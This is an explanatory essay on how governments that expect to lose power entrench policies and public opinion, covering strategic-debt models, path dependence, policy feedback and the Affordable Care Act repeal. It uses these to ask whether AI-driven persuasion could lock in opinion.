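# Could AI persuasion lock in public opinion when rival parties take turns in power?

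## What can be locked in when parties take turns in power?

In most democracies, parties lose power from time to time and often win it back. A party that wins an election can pass laws, create agencies and sign contracts, but it knows that a rival will probably hold the same powers in a few years and may use them to undo its work. Governments therefore try to make their decisions last. They write some into constitutions, build programmes whose beneficiaries will fight to keep them, and occasionally change the election rules to make it harder for the rival to return to power.

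A newer worry is that AI, by writing persuasive messages and adjusting them to each reader, may make it cheap for a government to change public opinion itself. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a ruling group can use such persuasion to make the public too expensive for its rival to win over. To judge whether this could happen, it helps to define "locking in" and specify what would be locked in.

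### Alternation, entrenchment, lock-in and path dependence

Alternation is the passing of government between rival parties or elites. A party can lose an election without losing power, since in a parliamentary system it can sometimes stay in government by finding new coalition partners. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet 2024) studied 2,488 national elections held between 1946 and 2018. It counts an electoral turnover when the incumbent fails to come first in votes or seats, and an executive turnover when someone else takes over the government. When a challenger finished just ahead in seats instead of just behind, the chance of an executive turnover rose by 38 percentage points. It would have risen by 100 if seats alone decided who governs. Lock-in depends on who ends up in office, since a party that wins a plurality but remains in opposition cannot repeal anything.

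Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, begin with the general idea that entrenchment makes political change harder than it otherwise would, or should, be. What counts as entrenched therefore depends on the baseline. The US Constitution is entrenched compared with an ordinary majority vote, because amending it takes supermajorities and passing a statute does not. If the baseline is instead the difficulty of creating the arrangement in the first place, the Constitution may not be entrenched at all, since its framers needed supermajorities too. The majority baseline is more natural for parties that alternate in power. By that baseline, entrenchment is any arrangement that makes a policy, party or rule harder to change than an ordinary majority decision would be.

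In *Democracy's Long Game*, the sociologist Paul Starr told DiMaggio that "entrenchment" covers the rule of law and public pensions as well as privilege, so it is not sinister by definition. Starr contrasts the politics of entrenchment with "ordinary politics", in which a budget goes up under one administration and down under the next, and the losers can try again later.

Lock-in is a state that persists because those able to change it are unwilling to accept the effort or losses that change would involve. It is the goal of entrenchment, but it can also arise in other ways. It need not be permanent, since change may become easier, or someone may take office who cares enough to accept the effort or losses.

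Path dependence concerns how a state of affairs came about. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complains that scholars use the term for two claims of very different strength. William Sewell's is that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones, which is hard to deny but explains little. Margaret Levi's is that once a country has started on a course, reversing it becomes very difficult. Pierson prefers Levi's version and illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the chance of red on the second draw is two in three, and after three reds in a row it is four in five. Over many draws the mix stabilises, but nobody can tell at the start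 whether it will be mostly red, mostly black or somewhere in between.

Early draws do not decide everything, however. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points to common-law courts, which give weight to past decisions but still overturn some of them. A process is path dependent if early events make some later outcomes much more likely than others, even if people can still change course without prohibitive difficulty. Lock-in does not require a long history, since a government can create it by signing a single contract with a ruinous penalty clause.

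Page also gives an example of alternation in which the past matters a great deal but nothing is locked in. In early Stuart England, men took turns in elected office without any real contest. Who held a seat at any given time depended on who had held it before, yet over the long run each eligible man held it about equally often.

### Popular, or locked in?

A policy may survive for decades simply because people like it. Levinson and Sachs observe that nobody describes the law against homicide as entrenched, because a majority would vote for it again. Social Security, the American public pension, is a harder case. Franklin Roosevelt boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it, and the usual explanation is that the programme created a powerful bloc of beneficiaries who can defeat a majority that would prefer something different. Another possible explanation is that support for old-age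 pensions has not fallen in eighty years. Levinson and Sachs concede that if this is the whole explanation, Social Security is no more entrenched than the law against homicide.

When parties alternate in power, we can test whether a policy is locked in by seeing what a party that dislikes it does once in office. If the party repeals the policy, or keeps it because its views have changed, the policy was not locked in. A popular policy is locked in only if a rival wants to change it, has the power to do so, and still finds the change too difficult or damaging. A policy's long survival under governments that support it is therefore poor evidence of lock-in. As Starr put it to DiMaggio, a pattern may look entrenched only because no determined opponent is trying to change it.

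Levinson and Sachs deliberately take voters' preferences as given, however those preferences came about, which matters a lot for persuasion. Suppose a government talks 80 percent of the public into supporting a policy. The policy then survives because a large majority wants it, and on their definition democracy is working as it should. They acknowledge that if people learn to like a pension scheme by living under it, one could treat their growing support as a barrier to change in its own right, but they leave this out for their purposes.

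A majority manufactured by persuasion may lock in a policy, even though it is not entrenchment in the legal sense. A party that wins office and wants to end the policy would first have to win back the public, and it may decide that this is not worth the effort.

### Four things that might be locked in

People arguing about lock-in often conflate four things: a party staying in office, a policy remaining law whoever governs, two parties jointly dominating politics, and the public continuing to hold a view. These can occur separately, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

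A party can lock in its hold on office without persuading the public or fixing policy in general. After Reconstruction, Democrats in the American South used force, fraud, poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away from almost all Black citizens and many poor whites. This secured the party's supremacy for generations, whatever the people shut out thought. White domination was the purpose of this arrangement, so keeping the party in office also kept that policy in place. But a party that cannot lose can still reverse itself on tariffs or schools whenever its leaders please.

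A policy can be locked in even when parties take turns in power. Control of the presidency and both houses of Congress has changed many times since Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in 1935, and the pension still exists. If organised beneficiaries explain its survival, it is an example of this kind of lock-in.

The Mexico City Policy shows that two parties can stay dominant while a policy swings back and forth between them. Under this American rule, foreign organisations that want US aid must certify that they will not perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with money from other sources. The Reagan administration announced it in 1984, and later administrations have rescinded and reinstated it along party lines. By January 2026 it had been in force for 23 of 42 years, according to *Abortion Policy on the Global Stage* (Kates and Moss, 2026). No third party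 has come close to winning the presidency in that time, and the two main parties help keep it that way with cumbersome rules about who may appear on the ballot. Their joint position is about as secure as anything in American politics, but the policy has never outlasted its supporters' time in the White House.

The climate of opinion might also be locked in. In many American states, clear majorities of voters favour term limits for legislators, but legislators have been reluctant to limit their own terms. Levinson and Sachs note that in most places that adopted term limits, voters had to bypass the legislature with a ballot initiative or referendum. So a large majority does not automatically get the policy it favours. It need not keep one party in power either, since a rival can drop its unpopular position and campaign on something else. To be locked in, rather than merely lopsided, opinion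 would have to withstand a serious attempt to change it, and the case of term limits does not settle whether it would.

### An invented country with one policy

An imaginary country, Lorvia, makes the reasoning easier to follow. It has two parties, which alternate in government for one term each, and one political issue, a motorway toll. Party A wants the toll and Party B wants to abolish it. The toll is in force if more than half of the public favours it, and not if less than half does. At exactly half, the government may choose. This is a strong simplification, since real governments can defy majority opinion, as American legislators do when they ignore public support for term limits. But it makes public opinion the constraint that a government faces.

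The support share, *p*, is the fraction of Lorvians who favour the toll. Cohesion is the distance between the support share and an even split, *p* = 0.50. It is 0.05 when *p* is 0.55, and 0.30 when *p* is either 0.80 or 0.20, because a public united against the toll is as cohesive as one united for it.

Kunievsky calls the even split maximal polarization. The model's index of polarization is one half minus the cohesion, so it is 0.50 when opinion divides evenly and zero when everyone agrees. The variance of opinion, *p*(1 − *p*), ranks publics in the same order. It is 0.25 at the even split, 0.16 at a support share of 0.80, and zero at unanimity.

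Most other people who write about polarization mean something else by it. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ideological polarization, the gap between political camps, from affective polarization, people's dislike for the other side. The Netherlands has a good deal of ideological polarization without much hostility, while Montenegro and Serbia have severe hostility although their main parties are largely moderate. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) points out that researchers mostly study ideological distance among politicians and hostility among the public.

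If Lorvians divide 50–50 over a toll that hardly any of them care about, they are as polarized as Kunievsky's index allows. But if 90 percent favour the toll and the other 10 percent are so angry that they no longer speak to their neighbours, the index is only 0.10. Kunievsky acknowledges other meanings of polarization and chose this one because it is convenient when there are only two options. We therefore can't infer from a rise in cohesion whether people get along, and "cohesive" in this sense is not praise.

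### Thinking one term ahead

A party will spend more to make a policy last if it cares more about the years after it leaves office. Economists express this with a discount factor, β, a number between 0 and 1. A benefit worth 10 in the next term counts as 10 × β today, so a patient party with a β of 0.9 values it at 9, and an impatient party with a β of 0.3 values it at 3.

It also depends on what the rival will do, which is usually worked out by backward induction, solving the last move first and then working back. A simple example leaves out Lorvian public opinion for now and has only two terms. Party A governs in the first and introduces the toll, and Party B governs in the second. Each term with the toll is worth 10 to Party A, and each term without it is worth 10 to Party B. Party A can also sign a contract with a road company. The contract costs Party A 4 to arrange, and Party B would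 then have to pay 12 in compensation to abolish the toll.

Party B would gain 10 by abolishing the toll, so it does so if there is no contract. Under the contract, it would also lose 12 by abolishing the toll, so it keeps it.

Party A can foresee all of this. Without the contract, it gets 10 in its own term and nothing afterwards. With the contract, it gets 10 − 4 = 6 in its own term, plus 10 × β for the next. If β is 0.5, the total is 11 and Party A signs. If β is 0.3, the total is 9 and it does not sign. The two options are equal when β is 0.4.

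Lock-in depends on the size of the compensation as much as on Party A's patience. Had the compensation been 8 instead of 12, Party B would have paid it and abolished the toll, and Party A would have wasted its 4. A barrier locks in an outcome only if it is larger than the rival's gain from reversing that outcome.

Public opinion can keep the toll in place without a contract. Party A might spend its term on persuasion and leave office with support for the toll at 0.80. Party B would have to bring that share down to 0.50 before it could abolish the toll. If moving opinion by thirty points costs more than abolition is worth to Party B, the toll stays, as it did under the contract.

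There are three obvious reasons to doubt that AI persuasion can lock in public opinion. First, opinions may drift back on their own, unlike the terms of a contract, which stay the same after the people who signed it have left office. Second, the technology that makes it cheap for Party A to raise support may make it equally cheap for Party B to lower it. Third, Party A may never reach 0.80, since *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that durable change in public opinion at scale will remain difficult even when AI is widely used. Can cheap, deliberate persuasion still create the kind of lock-in that institutions create, strong enough to hold against a rival that wants the change, has won office and has the same tools?

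## How do governments that expect to lose power bind their successors?

In the Lorvian example, Party A protected the toll with a contract that Party B would inherit. Economists have modeled this strategy since the late 1980s. Most of their models are about public debt, on which a new government still owes interest even if it repeals its predecessor's laws.

### Leaving the bill to the other side

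*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) opens with a line from the New York Times about Ronald Reagan's budget deficit. The newspaper called the deficit the president's child, "and secretly, he loves it", because it discouraged new spending on welfare. In the paper's model, a government has a good reason to welcome a deficit.

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, two parties take office at random. They agree about taxes and differ only over how to spend the revenue. For example, one might want defence and the other welfare. Neither can dictate what a later government taxes or spends. Only debt passes from one government to the next, and by assumption every government honours the debts it inherits.

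More borrowing today means higher taxes and less public spending later. Both parties dislike the higher taxes, but today's government minds the lost spending only if it expects to still be in office, because otherwise the cuts fall on its rival's projects. So a government borrows more the more likely it is to lose the next election, while a planner certain to stay in office would not borrow at all. In the 1990 journal version, debt also grows with the distance between the parties' priorities, because a party that places less value on its rival's projects minds less when they are cut.

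A simplified version has two terms, and the government collects 1 unit of revenue in each. In the first term it can borrow *b* at zero interest, which whoever governs in the second must repay. Each party values only its own project and spends only on that. Spending *g* on that project is worth √*g* to the party, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The incumbent stays in office for the second term with probability *q*.

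The incumbent spends 1 + *b* now and, if it survives the election, 1 − *b* later. It therefore chooses *b* to maximise

√(1 + *b*) + *q*√(1 − *b*).

A little more borrowing is worth 1/(2√(1 + *b*)) per unit today and costs *q*/(2√(1 − *b*)) per unit, on average, tomorrow. The incumbent stops where these are equal, which means that 1 − *b* = *q*²(1 + *b*), or

*b* = (1 − *q*²)/(1 + *q*²).

| Chance of staying in office (*q*) | Borrowing (*b*) | Spending in the first term | Left to spend in the second |
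|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

In one example, an incumbent with even odds of losing power spends 60 percent of the next term's revenue in advance. The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that revenue is fixed and that borrowing never leads to higher taxes.

Both parties lose from this habit. Suppose each has an even chance of governing in either term. If budgets balance, each can expect 0.5 from each term, a total of 1. If whoever wins the first term borrows 0.6, each can expect 0.5 × √1.6 + 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.95. Both would therefore agree to a rule against borrowing before the first election, but whoever won would then want to break it.

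Alesina and Tabellini also found that an incumbent may leave a surplus instead of debt when both parties put some value on both kinds of spending. The incumbent foresees that a successor short of money might make its deepest cuts in the items it likes less, which are the ones the outgoing party likes most. Debt is more likely if each kind of spending has a minimum, because the successor may then have nothing left to cut except its own favourites. An outgoing government therefore has to guess what its successor would cut before deciding whether to leave it short of money.

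### The stubborn conservative

Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, suppose that the parties disagree about how much to spend in total, not about what to spend the money on. A conservative government that knows a higher-spending one will replace it borrows to cut taxes, which leaves its successor to choose between raising taxes steeply and spending less than it wanted. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would choose if each were in power throughout.

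Extra borrowing is wasteful because it makes taxes too low now and too high later. A government is "stubborn" to the extent that it cares more about getting its preferred level of spending than about avoiding this waste. A conservative government that is more stubborn than its successor borrows more than it would if it were staying in power.

A left-wing government has the opposite incentive. If it expects conservatives to follow, it raises taxes and pays down debt, because a successor with more money will spend more. It may also bind its successor more directly. *Precommitted Government Spending and Partisan Politics* (Watkins and Bohn, 2011) models a "stubborn liberal" who commits money in advance to continuing programmes, which stops a later conservative government from making decisive cuts.

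### A test in Swedish municipalities

Alesina and Tabellini's model predicts that any government that fears defeat will borrow, while Persson and Svensson's predicts this only of right-wing governments. National data are poorly suited to testing these predictions because each country holds few elections and budget rules differ between countries. Four earlier studies had found no systematic evidence that governments use debt strategically.

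Pettersson-Lidbom (2001) studied Swedish municipalities in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*. The municipalities had a legal right to borrow, operated under the same rules and all held elections at the same time, every three years. The data cover 277 municipalities from 1974 to 1994. The analysis excludes governments that belonged to neither bloc, leaving 1,628 observations.

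The hard part is measuring how likely a government thought it was to lose. One can use the actual election result, but it may differ from what the government expected, and such errors make the estimated effect too small. Pettersson-Lidbom therefore also predicted each government's risk of losing from how often power changed hands in its municipality. Over seven elections, 117 municipalities had no change of power and 90 had three or more.

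The comparison accounted for inherited debt, population, age structure, income and the year. A right-wing government certain to lose left 1,654 kronor more debt per resident than one certain to stay, about 15 percent of the average debt. A left-wing government certain to lose left 1,279 kronor less, or 11 percent. When actual election results replaced the predicted risk of losing, the figure for the right fell to 577 kronor, while the figure for the left hardly changed. With both measures, the effects ran in opposite directions, as Persson and Svensson predicted. These opposite effects explain why municipalities with frequent changes of power did not build up debt any faster than the rest.

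Because the method uses each municipality's record of turnover to predict defeat, it cannot also control for every other lasting difference between municipalities. A volatile local economy, for example, might cause both frequent changes of government and frequent borrowing, but it could produce these results only by raising debt under the right and lowering it under the left, which is harder to believe. Pettersson-Lidbom also reports a companion analysis that controls for lasting differences by tracking changes within each municipality. In it, right-wing governments that went on to lose raised debt by about 12 percent around the election, against 6 percent for those that won. Left-wing governments that lost raised it by 1.5 percent, against 7.2 percent for those that won.

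The debt did constrain the next government. In an earlier version of the study, Pettersson Lidbom (1999) found that newly elected governments cut spending and raised taxes more if they had inherited more debt. But the effect faded, because only about 73 percent of a municipality's debt carried over from one election to the next. At that rate, an extra 1,654 kronor of debt would shrink to about 640 after three more terms.

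### Changing who wins

So far the incumbent has taken its chance of re-election as given. But what it leaves behind may also change that chance, so the same act can protect both the party's policy and its hold on office. Aghion and Bolton (1990), in *Government domestic debt and the risk of default*, consider a conservative government that runs up debt so that a socialist rival will have no room to spend. The socialists then have less to offer their supporters at the election.

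*How Cynical Can an Incumbent Be* (Milesi-Ferretti and Spolaore, 1994) models a government that can spend money on things that benefit everyone or on favours for its own supporters. A party prone to granting favours is at a disadvantage when the election is about spending. It may therefore choose to collect public money inefficiently, so that there is less to spend and voters care less about how each party would spend it. The voters are rational and nobody has deceived them, but they are choosing in a situation that the incumbent has deliberately made worse.

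James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century, tried to change the electorate itself. His support came from the poor Irish, and the city's rich Protestants of English descent opposed him at every election. Glaeser and Shleifer (2005), in *The Curley Effect*, argue that he used the city's budget and repeated ethnic insults to encourage the Protestants to leave. They call any attempt to enlarge one's political base through policies that make the place poorer the "Curley effect".

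In a hypothetical town of 100,000 voters, 45,000 belong to the mayor's own group. The mayor wins 80 percent of that group and 20 percent of everyone else, and loses with 47 percent of the vote. If 20,000 voters from outside the group then move away, the mayor wins with 43,000 of 80,000 votes, almost 54 percent, even though no voter has changed sides.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the leader taxes one group and gives the proceeds to the other, wasting some of the money. This benefits the leader if people vote mainly by group, if the taxed group moves away readily, and if the waste is not too great. The policy works because the taxed group can leave easily, and since people take years to move, only a patient politician will pursue it. Economists often argue, by contrast, that residents' freedom to leave keeps a city government in check, and that a leader who plans far ahead will avoid wrecking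 the local economy.

The evidence that Curley's policies drove residents out of Boston is suggestive at best. He built playgrounds in Irish districts while the cobblestones of Beacon Hill fell apart. Between 1910 and 1950, Boston's population grew by 19.5 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for Massachusetts and 63.9 percent for the United States. But streetcars and automobiles were drawing people to the suburbs anyway, and Glaeser and Shleifer do not estimate how many would have stayed under a different mayor.

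Curley's own hold on office was also shaky. He won the mayoralty in 1914, 1921, 1929 and 1945, and lost in 1917, 1937, 1941, 1949, 1951 and 1955. No member of the old Protestant elite won it after 1925, so his later defeats were to opponents from outside that elite. To the extent that Curley reshaped Boston, the change helped Irish politicians in general, including those who ran against him. This fits the model, in which driving voters out helps a leader less if the challenger is likely to come from the leader's own group.

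Detroit's election results fit Glaeser and Shleifer's theory better. In 1973 the city elected its first Black mayor, Coleman Young, by four points in a vote that split along racial lines. Young won every later election by at least 12 points, while the Black share of the population rose from 43.7 percent in 1970 to 75.7 percent in 1990. Yet Young always claimed to support integration, and Glaeser and Shleifer concede that they cannot be sure he had a deliberate strategy of driving white residents out. Suburbanisation, the decline of the car industry and racist hostility to Young also led white residents to leave.

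In an earlier version of the paper, Glaeser and Shleifer (2002) discuss an example closer to shaping opinion. British manual workers voted Labour largely out of class loyalty, so Labour governments, they suggest, had an interest in keeping them working class. A top tax rate that reached 83 percent in Harold Wilson's time left little reward for moving up into management, and nationalisation kept people in unionised jobs in declining industries. But a party that only wanted to redistribute income and save jobs would have done much the same, so the policies alone are weak evidence of a plan to shape the electorate.

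### Agencies that are hard to sabotage

A government that wants a particular policy to last can protect the agency that carries it out. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that governing groups do this because they know they may soon lose power. They write detailed rules into the agency's founding law, staff it with professionals who will defend their independence, and limit politicians' oversight. These protections make the agency harder for the next government to sabotage, but also less effective, even for the people who created it.

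Insulation from successors works better where laws are hard to pass. In the United States, many people can block a bill, so a rule that becomes law is fairly safe from repeal. In a parliamentary system, the next majority can simply repeal it.

de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, objects that Moe treated the fear of losing power as if it were the same for everyone. Two of Moe's main examples were the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Environmentalists and consumer groups had long been outsiders and could not expect their influence to last, so it made sense for them to accept a clumsy agency in exchange for a durable one. Business usually gets its way. It would be paying for the clumsiness in every term and would seldom need the protection.

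In de Figueiredo's model, when one side is a strong favourite, only the weaker side insulates its programmes. As the odds approach 50–50, it becomes more common for both sides to insulate or for neither to.

### When rivals leave each other's work alone

Neither side needs to insulate its programme if each can trust the other to leave it in place. De Figueiredo uses an infinitely repeated game to work out when such trust is possible. In each term, one of two groups takes office at random, runs its own programme and decides whether to scrap the other's. If only one programme stands, it is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to the rival. If both stand, each group gets *s*, which is less than 1. Both start by leaving the other's programme in place, but after one breach, each scraps the other's whenever it is in office from then on.

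Suppose a group holds office in any given term with probability *q* and has a discount factor of β. Keeping the truce gives it *s* in every term, a total of *s*/(1 − β). Breaking the truce gives it 1 now and, from then on, 1 only in the terms when it governs, a total of 1 + β*q*/(1 − β). It keeps the truce if

*s* ≥ 1 − β(1 − *q*).

With β at 0.9 and even odds, both groups keep the truce if *s* is at least 0.55. If one group has an 80 percent chance of winning each time, it keeps the truce only if *s* is at least 0.82, while the weaker group needs only 0.28. The stronger group is more tempted to break the truce because it will seldom be out of office to suffer the consequences. Close competition therefore makes restraint easier, which is not what one would expect from Moe's account. Restraint is easier still under strict alternation, where the groups swap places every term. The threshold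 then falls to 1/(1 + β), or about 0.53, because whoever breaks the truce will suffer the consequences in the next term.

In the version published in 2002, de Figueiredo ties the result about close competition to political systems with few veto points (places where someone can block a decision).

Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000), in *The dynamics of political compromise*, study a truce over money. Two parties divide a fixed sum in every period, and whichever is in power decides the division. It may still leave something for the other party, because it expects the other to do the same for it later. Both can gain from this even though the sum is fixed. With the square-root values from the debt example, half of the sum in every term is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, while all of it half the time is worth only 0.5 on average. With 0.71 in the formula above, a truce under even odds holds if β is at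 least 0.59.

A party's power in this model can also grow or fade while it is in office. The governing party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it was stronger earlier in the same spell in office. Dixit, Grossman and Gul also found that supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain whoever is in power, can reduce compromise between the parties. This is probably because a party the constitution already protects has less to fear if compromise breaks down.

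Rivals bind each other in some models and compromise in others partly because the models are built differently. The two-term debt example has no third term in which one party could punish the other. Alesina and Tabellini also analyse a game without end, but they assume that governments respond only to the debt they inherit, not to who ran it up. They acknowledge that this leaves out strategies based on reputation. If parties could retaliate, the rule against borrowing that both wanted before the election might hold without anyone to enforce it.

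In practice, a truce needs parties that care enough about later terms, gain enough from sharing, and can retaliate if the other side breaks it. Policies that change who wins are dangerous because they can weaken that last condition. If Party A's breach makes Party B less likely ever to govern again, Party B's threat to retaliate loses much of its force. *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power* models parties whose policies alter their political strength. In the model, the parties always compromise if the next election is far enough away, but may become deadlocked for long periods as it approaches. Strategic debt leaves the injured party better able to retaliate than such policies do. Even so, Swedish parties that faced each other every three years for two decades kept using it.

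### From debt to opinion

A government that wants to bind its successor needs something that will outlast it and that the successor will find hard to change. It has little reason to do this unless it expects to lose power. At first sight, public opinion could serve the same purpose as debt, because it persists after an election and a party that wants to change it has to spend time and money.

But a debt has a creditor, who can sue or stop lending if the government does not pay, whereas nobody has such a claim on Lorvians' support for a motorway toll. Debt also constrains a new government whatever its plans, while support for the toll constrains Party B only if it wants to abolish the toll. Opinion can bind a new government as debt does only if it stays roughly where the last government left it. In Sweden, even debt, which is backed by contracts, lost about a quarter of its influence with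 each term.

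## Why do some policies and party systems survive a change of government?

Roosevelt meant Social Security to outlast its opponents. Medicare, the public health insurance that Congress created for older Americans in 1965, has proved about as hard to remove, but Levinson and Sachs see no reason to think its designers planned for this. Some of their other examples look accidental. The tax deduction for mortgage interest created a constituency of homeowners and lenders that defends it very effectively. In 1970 Congress exempted existing coal-fired power plants from the strictest rules of the Clean Air Act, and the plants' owners later obstructed climate measures.

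Strategic debt makes sense only for a government that looks beyond its own term. Unplanned lock-in doesn't require this foresight, which matters because politicians are often impatient. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances. Stockman saw no point in wasting political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Pierson thinks Stockman was unusual only in admitting that he thought this way. Impatience can even help an old policy survive, because a government that replaces it bears the burden of switching now, while most of the benefits arrive under a later government.

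### The urn, draw by draw

The usual account of unplanned lock-in comes from the economics of technology. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. When one technology gets ahead, perhaps by luck, it becomes more attractive and its lead grows. It may take the whole market even if a rival would have been better in the long run.

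Pierson's urn, which mathematicians call a Pólya urn, is a simple version of the same process. It starts with one red ball and one black, and each ball drawn goes back with another of its colour. One possible run goes like this:

| Draw | Chance of red | Ball drawn | Urn afterwards | Red share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | red | 2 red, 1 black | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | red | 3 red, 1 black | 75% |
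| 3 | 75% | black | 3 red, 2 black | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | red | 4 red, 2 black | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | red | 5 red, 2 black | 71% |

The black ball on the third draw cut the red share by 15 points. If the urn had already held 71 red balls and 29 black, another black ball would have cut it by less than one point. The share therefore settles as the urn fills.

Before the first draw, every final share of red balls from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the first ball is red, the chance that red ends up with a majority rises from one half to three quarters. If the first three are red, it rises to 15 in 16.

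Outside intervention also has a much larger effect early on. Suppose someone who favours black adds five black balls after the first draw, when the urn holds two red and one black. The red share falls from 67 to 25 percent. If they wait until the urn holds 200 red and 100 black, adding five black balls lowers the red share only to 66 percent. Arthur similarly argues that ordinary taxes and subsidies may no longer be able to dislodge a technology once it is far enough ahead.

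### Why politics might work like this

Arthur gives four reasons why a technology that gets ahead may get further ahead. The technology may be expensive to set up but cheap to continue. People get better at using it. It may be more useful when others use it too, as a telephone is. And people may choose the technology they expect to win, because they do not want to be stuck with the loser.

Pierson finds all four in politics, along with other reasons why change is hard. A citizen who dislikes the pension law can't choose a different one, the way a worker with a bad boss can look for another job. Finishing second in an election may be worth nothing, so people put their effort where they expect others to put theirs. Those in power can rewrite the rules in their own favour. It's hard to tell which policies are working, so people tend to accept the evidence that fits what they already believe.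 Pierson concludes that basic political outlooks are path dependent too.

Economists have disputed the theory even as an account of markets. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets seldom stay stuck with a worse technology when a better one is available, because investors can make money by backing the better one early. Pierson replies that this argument does not apply well to politics, because nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for it.

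As evidence of persistence, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (or half that, for groups open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and 10 were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. This persistence is impressive, but its cause is unclear, because an association that stayed useful to its members would also have lasted.

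### Programmes that create their own defenders

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a policy changes the politics around it. A pension scheme, for example, creates millions of pensioners who would lose money if it were cut.

Levinson and Sachs mention two things besides organised beneficiaries and growing approval that might have protected Social Security. Workers who had paid earmarked taxes came to feel that the government owed them a pension. Roosevelt said the taxes were there to give contributors a moral and political claim to their pensions. Others counted on the pension and saved less, so abolishing it would leave them poorer than if it had never existed.

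Social Security has survived opponents in office. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed a sharp cut in benefits for people who retired early, and the Senate, which Reagan's party controlled, voted 96–0 against it. George W. Bush spent much of 2005 campaigning to divert part of the payroll tax into private accounts, but neither house of Congress voted on the plan, even though Republicans controlled both. Politicians have been able to trim the programme when they could share the blame, as in 1983, when the two parties agreed to raise the retirement age and tax some benefits.

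### The failed repeal of the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act shows policy feedback more clearly, because its opponents later won the power to repeal it. Barack Obama signed the law in 2010. It expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, in states that agreed to take part. It also subsidised private insurance for others and fined those who had none. Republicans campaigned against the law in four elections in a row. In January 2016 Congress passed their bill to repeal most of it, but Obama vetoed the bill.

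A year later Republicans held the presidency, the House and the Senate. In July 2017 the Senate rejected a bill much like the one Obama had vetoed, by 45 votes to 55. Seven Republicans voted against it, including six who had voted for the earlier version when a veto was certain. Two days later a much narrower repeal failed by 49 votes to 51, with three Republicans opposed.

By the test from the toll example, this looks like lock-in, because a party that wanted to end the policy took office and did not end it. Either interests or opinion could have stopped it, and many interests were at stake. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House's repeal bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. Hospitals, doctors' groups and several Republican governors objected. Five of the seven Republican senators who voted against the first bill came from states that had expanded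 Medicaid, so their states stood to lose federal money and their constituents stood to lose insurance.

Public opinion is a less plausible explanation for the law's survival, at least as the original cause. The law did not become more popular in its first six years. KFF, a health-policy organisation that polls on it regularly, found that 46 percent of Americans viewed it favourably in April 2010 and 43 percent in November 2016. Support then rose to about 50 percent by the summer of 2017, when people were in danger of losing it. That danger seems to have increased support, although the replacement bills were very unpopular and may have made the existing law look better by comparison.

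Senate rules also made it difficult to write a replacement that worked. Republicans had 52 seats, short of the 60 votes most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster, so they used a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes many kinds of provision.

The law survived by one vote, so it is hard to call it firmly locked in. If John McCain, one of the three, had voted the other way on the narrower bill, the vice-president could have broken the tie and sent it on to the House. Later in 2017, Congress removed the fine for going without insurance. In 2025 a Republican Congress made deep cuts to Medicaid and added a work requirement, changes that the Congressional Budget Office expected to leave about ten million more people uninsured by 2034. But Congress kept the Medicaid expansion itself.

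### Formal and functional entrenchment

Congress could repeal Social Security or the Affordable Care Act with an ordinary statute, but doing so would be politically difficult. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment. Formal entrenchment, by contrast, relies on the rules for voting, legislating or amending the constitution.

Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that controls the US government, wants strict climate regulation and expects to lose power. It could try to amend the Constitution, which is nearly impossible, or pass a law that forbids its own repeal, which the courts would not enforce. It could rig the election rules. It could issue tradeable emissions permits, whose owners would have a reason to defend the system because repeal would make their permits worthless. It could also drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less influence on American politics,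 or hand decisions to a sympathetic agency. Levinson and Sachs argue that all of these methods have much the same effect, although American law treats only some of them as suspect.

In Wisconsin, for example, the Republican legislature passed a law in 2011 that sharply restricted collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which usually help Democrats at elections. It exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor, Scott Walker. The law was supposed to help Republicans stay in office, and the party's leader in the state senate said that with the unions' money gone, Obama would find it much harder to win re-election. Obama carried Wisconsin in 2012 anyway, and Walker lost the governorship in 2018. But the law survived, because Walker's Democratic successor could not persuade the legislature, which Republicans still controlled with the help of districts they had drawn themselves,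 to repeal it.

Formal protection isn't always stronger than informal protection. In 2007 the legal scholar Ernest Young predicted that Social Security's old-age support was less likely to be abolished in the next ten years than the constitutional right to abortion. Social Security is still in place, while the Supreme Court ended the abortion right in 2022, five years after the period Young's prediction covered.

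Entrenchment is hard to distinguish from ordinary politics if it includes functional methods. Levinson and Sachs admit that nearly everything a government does, from starting a war to building a school, changes what its successors can do. Counting only intended constraints would narrow the category, but it would exclude unintended ones that bind a new government just as tightly.
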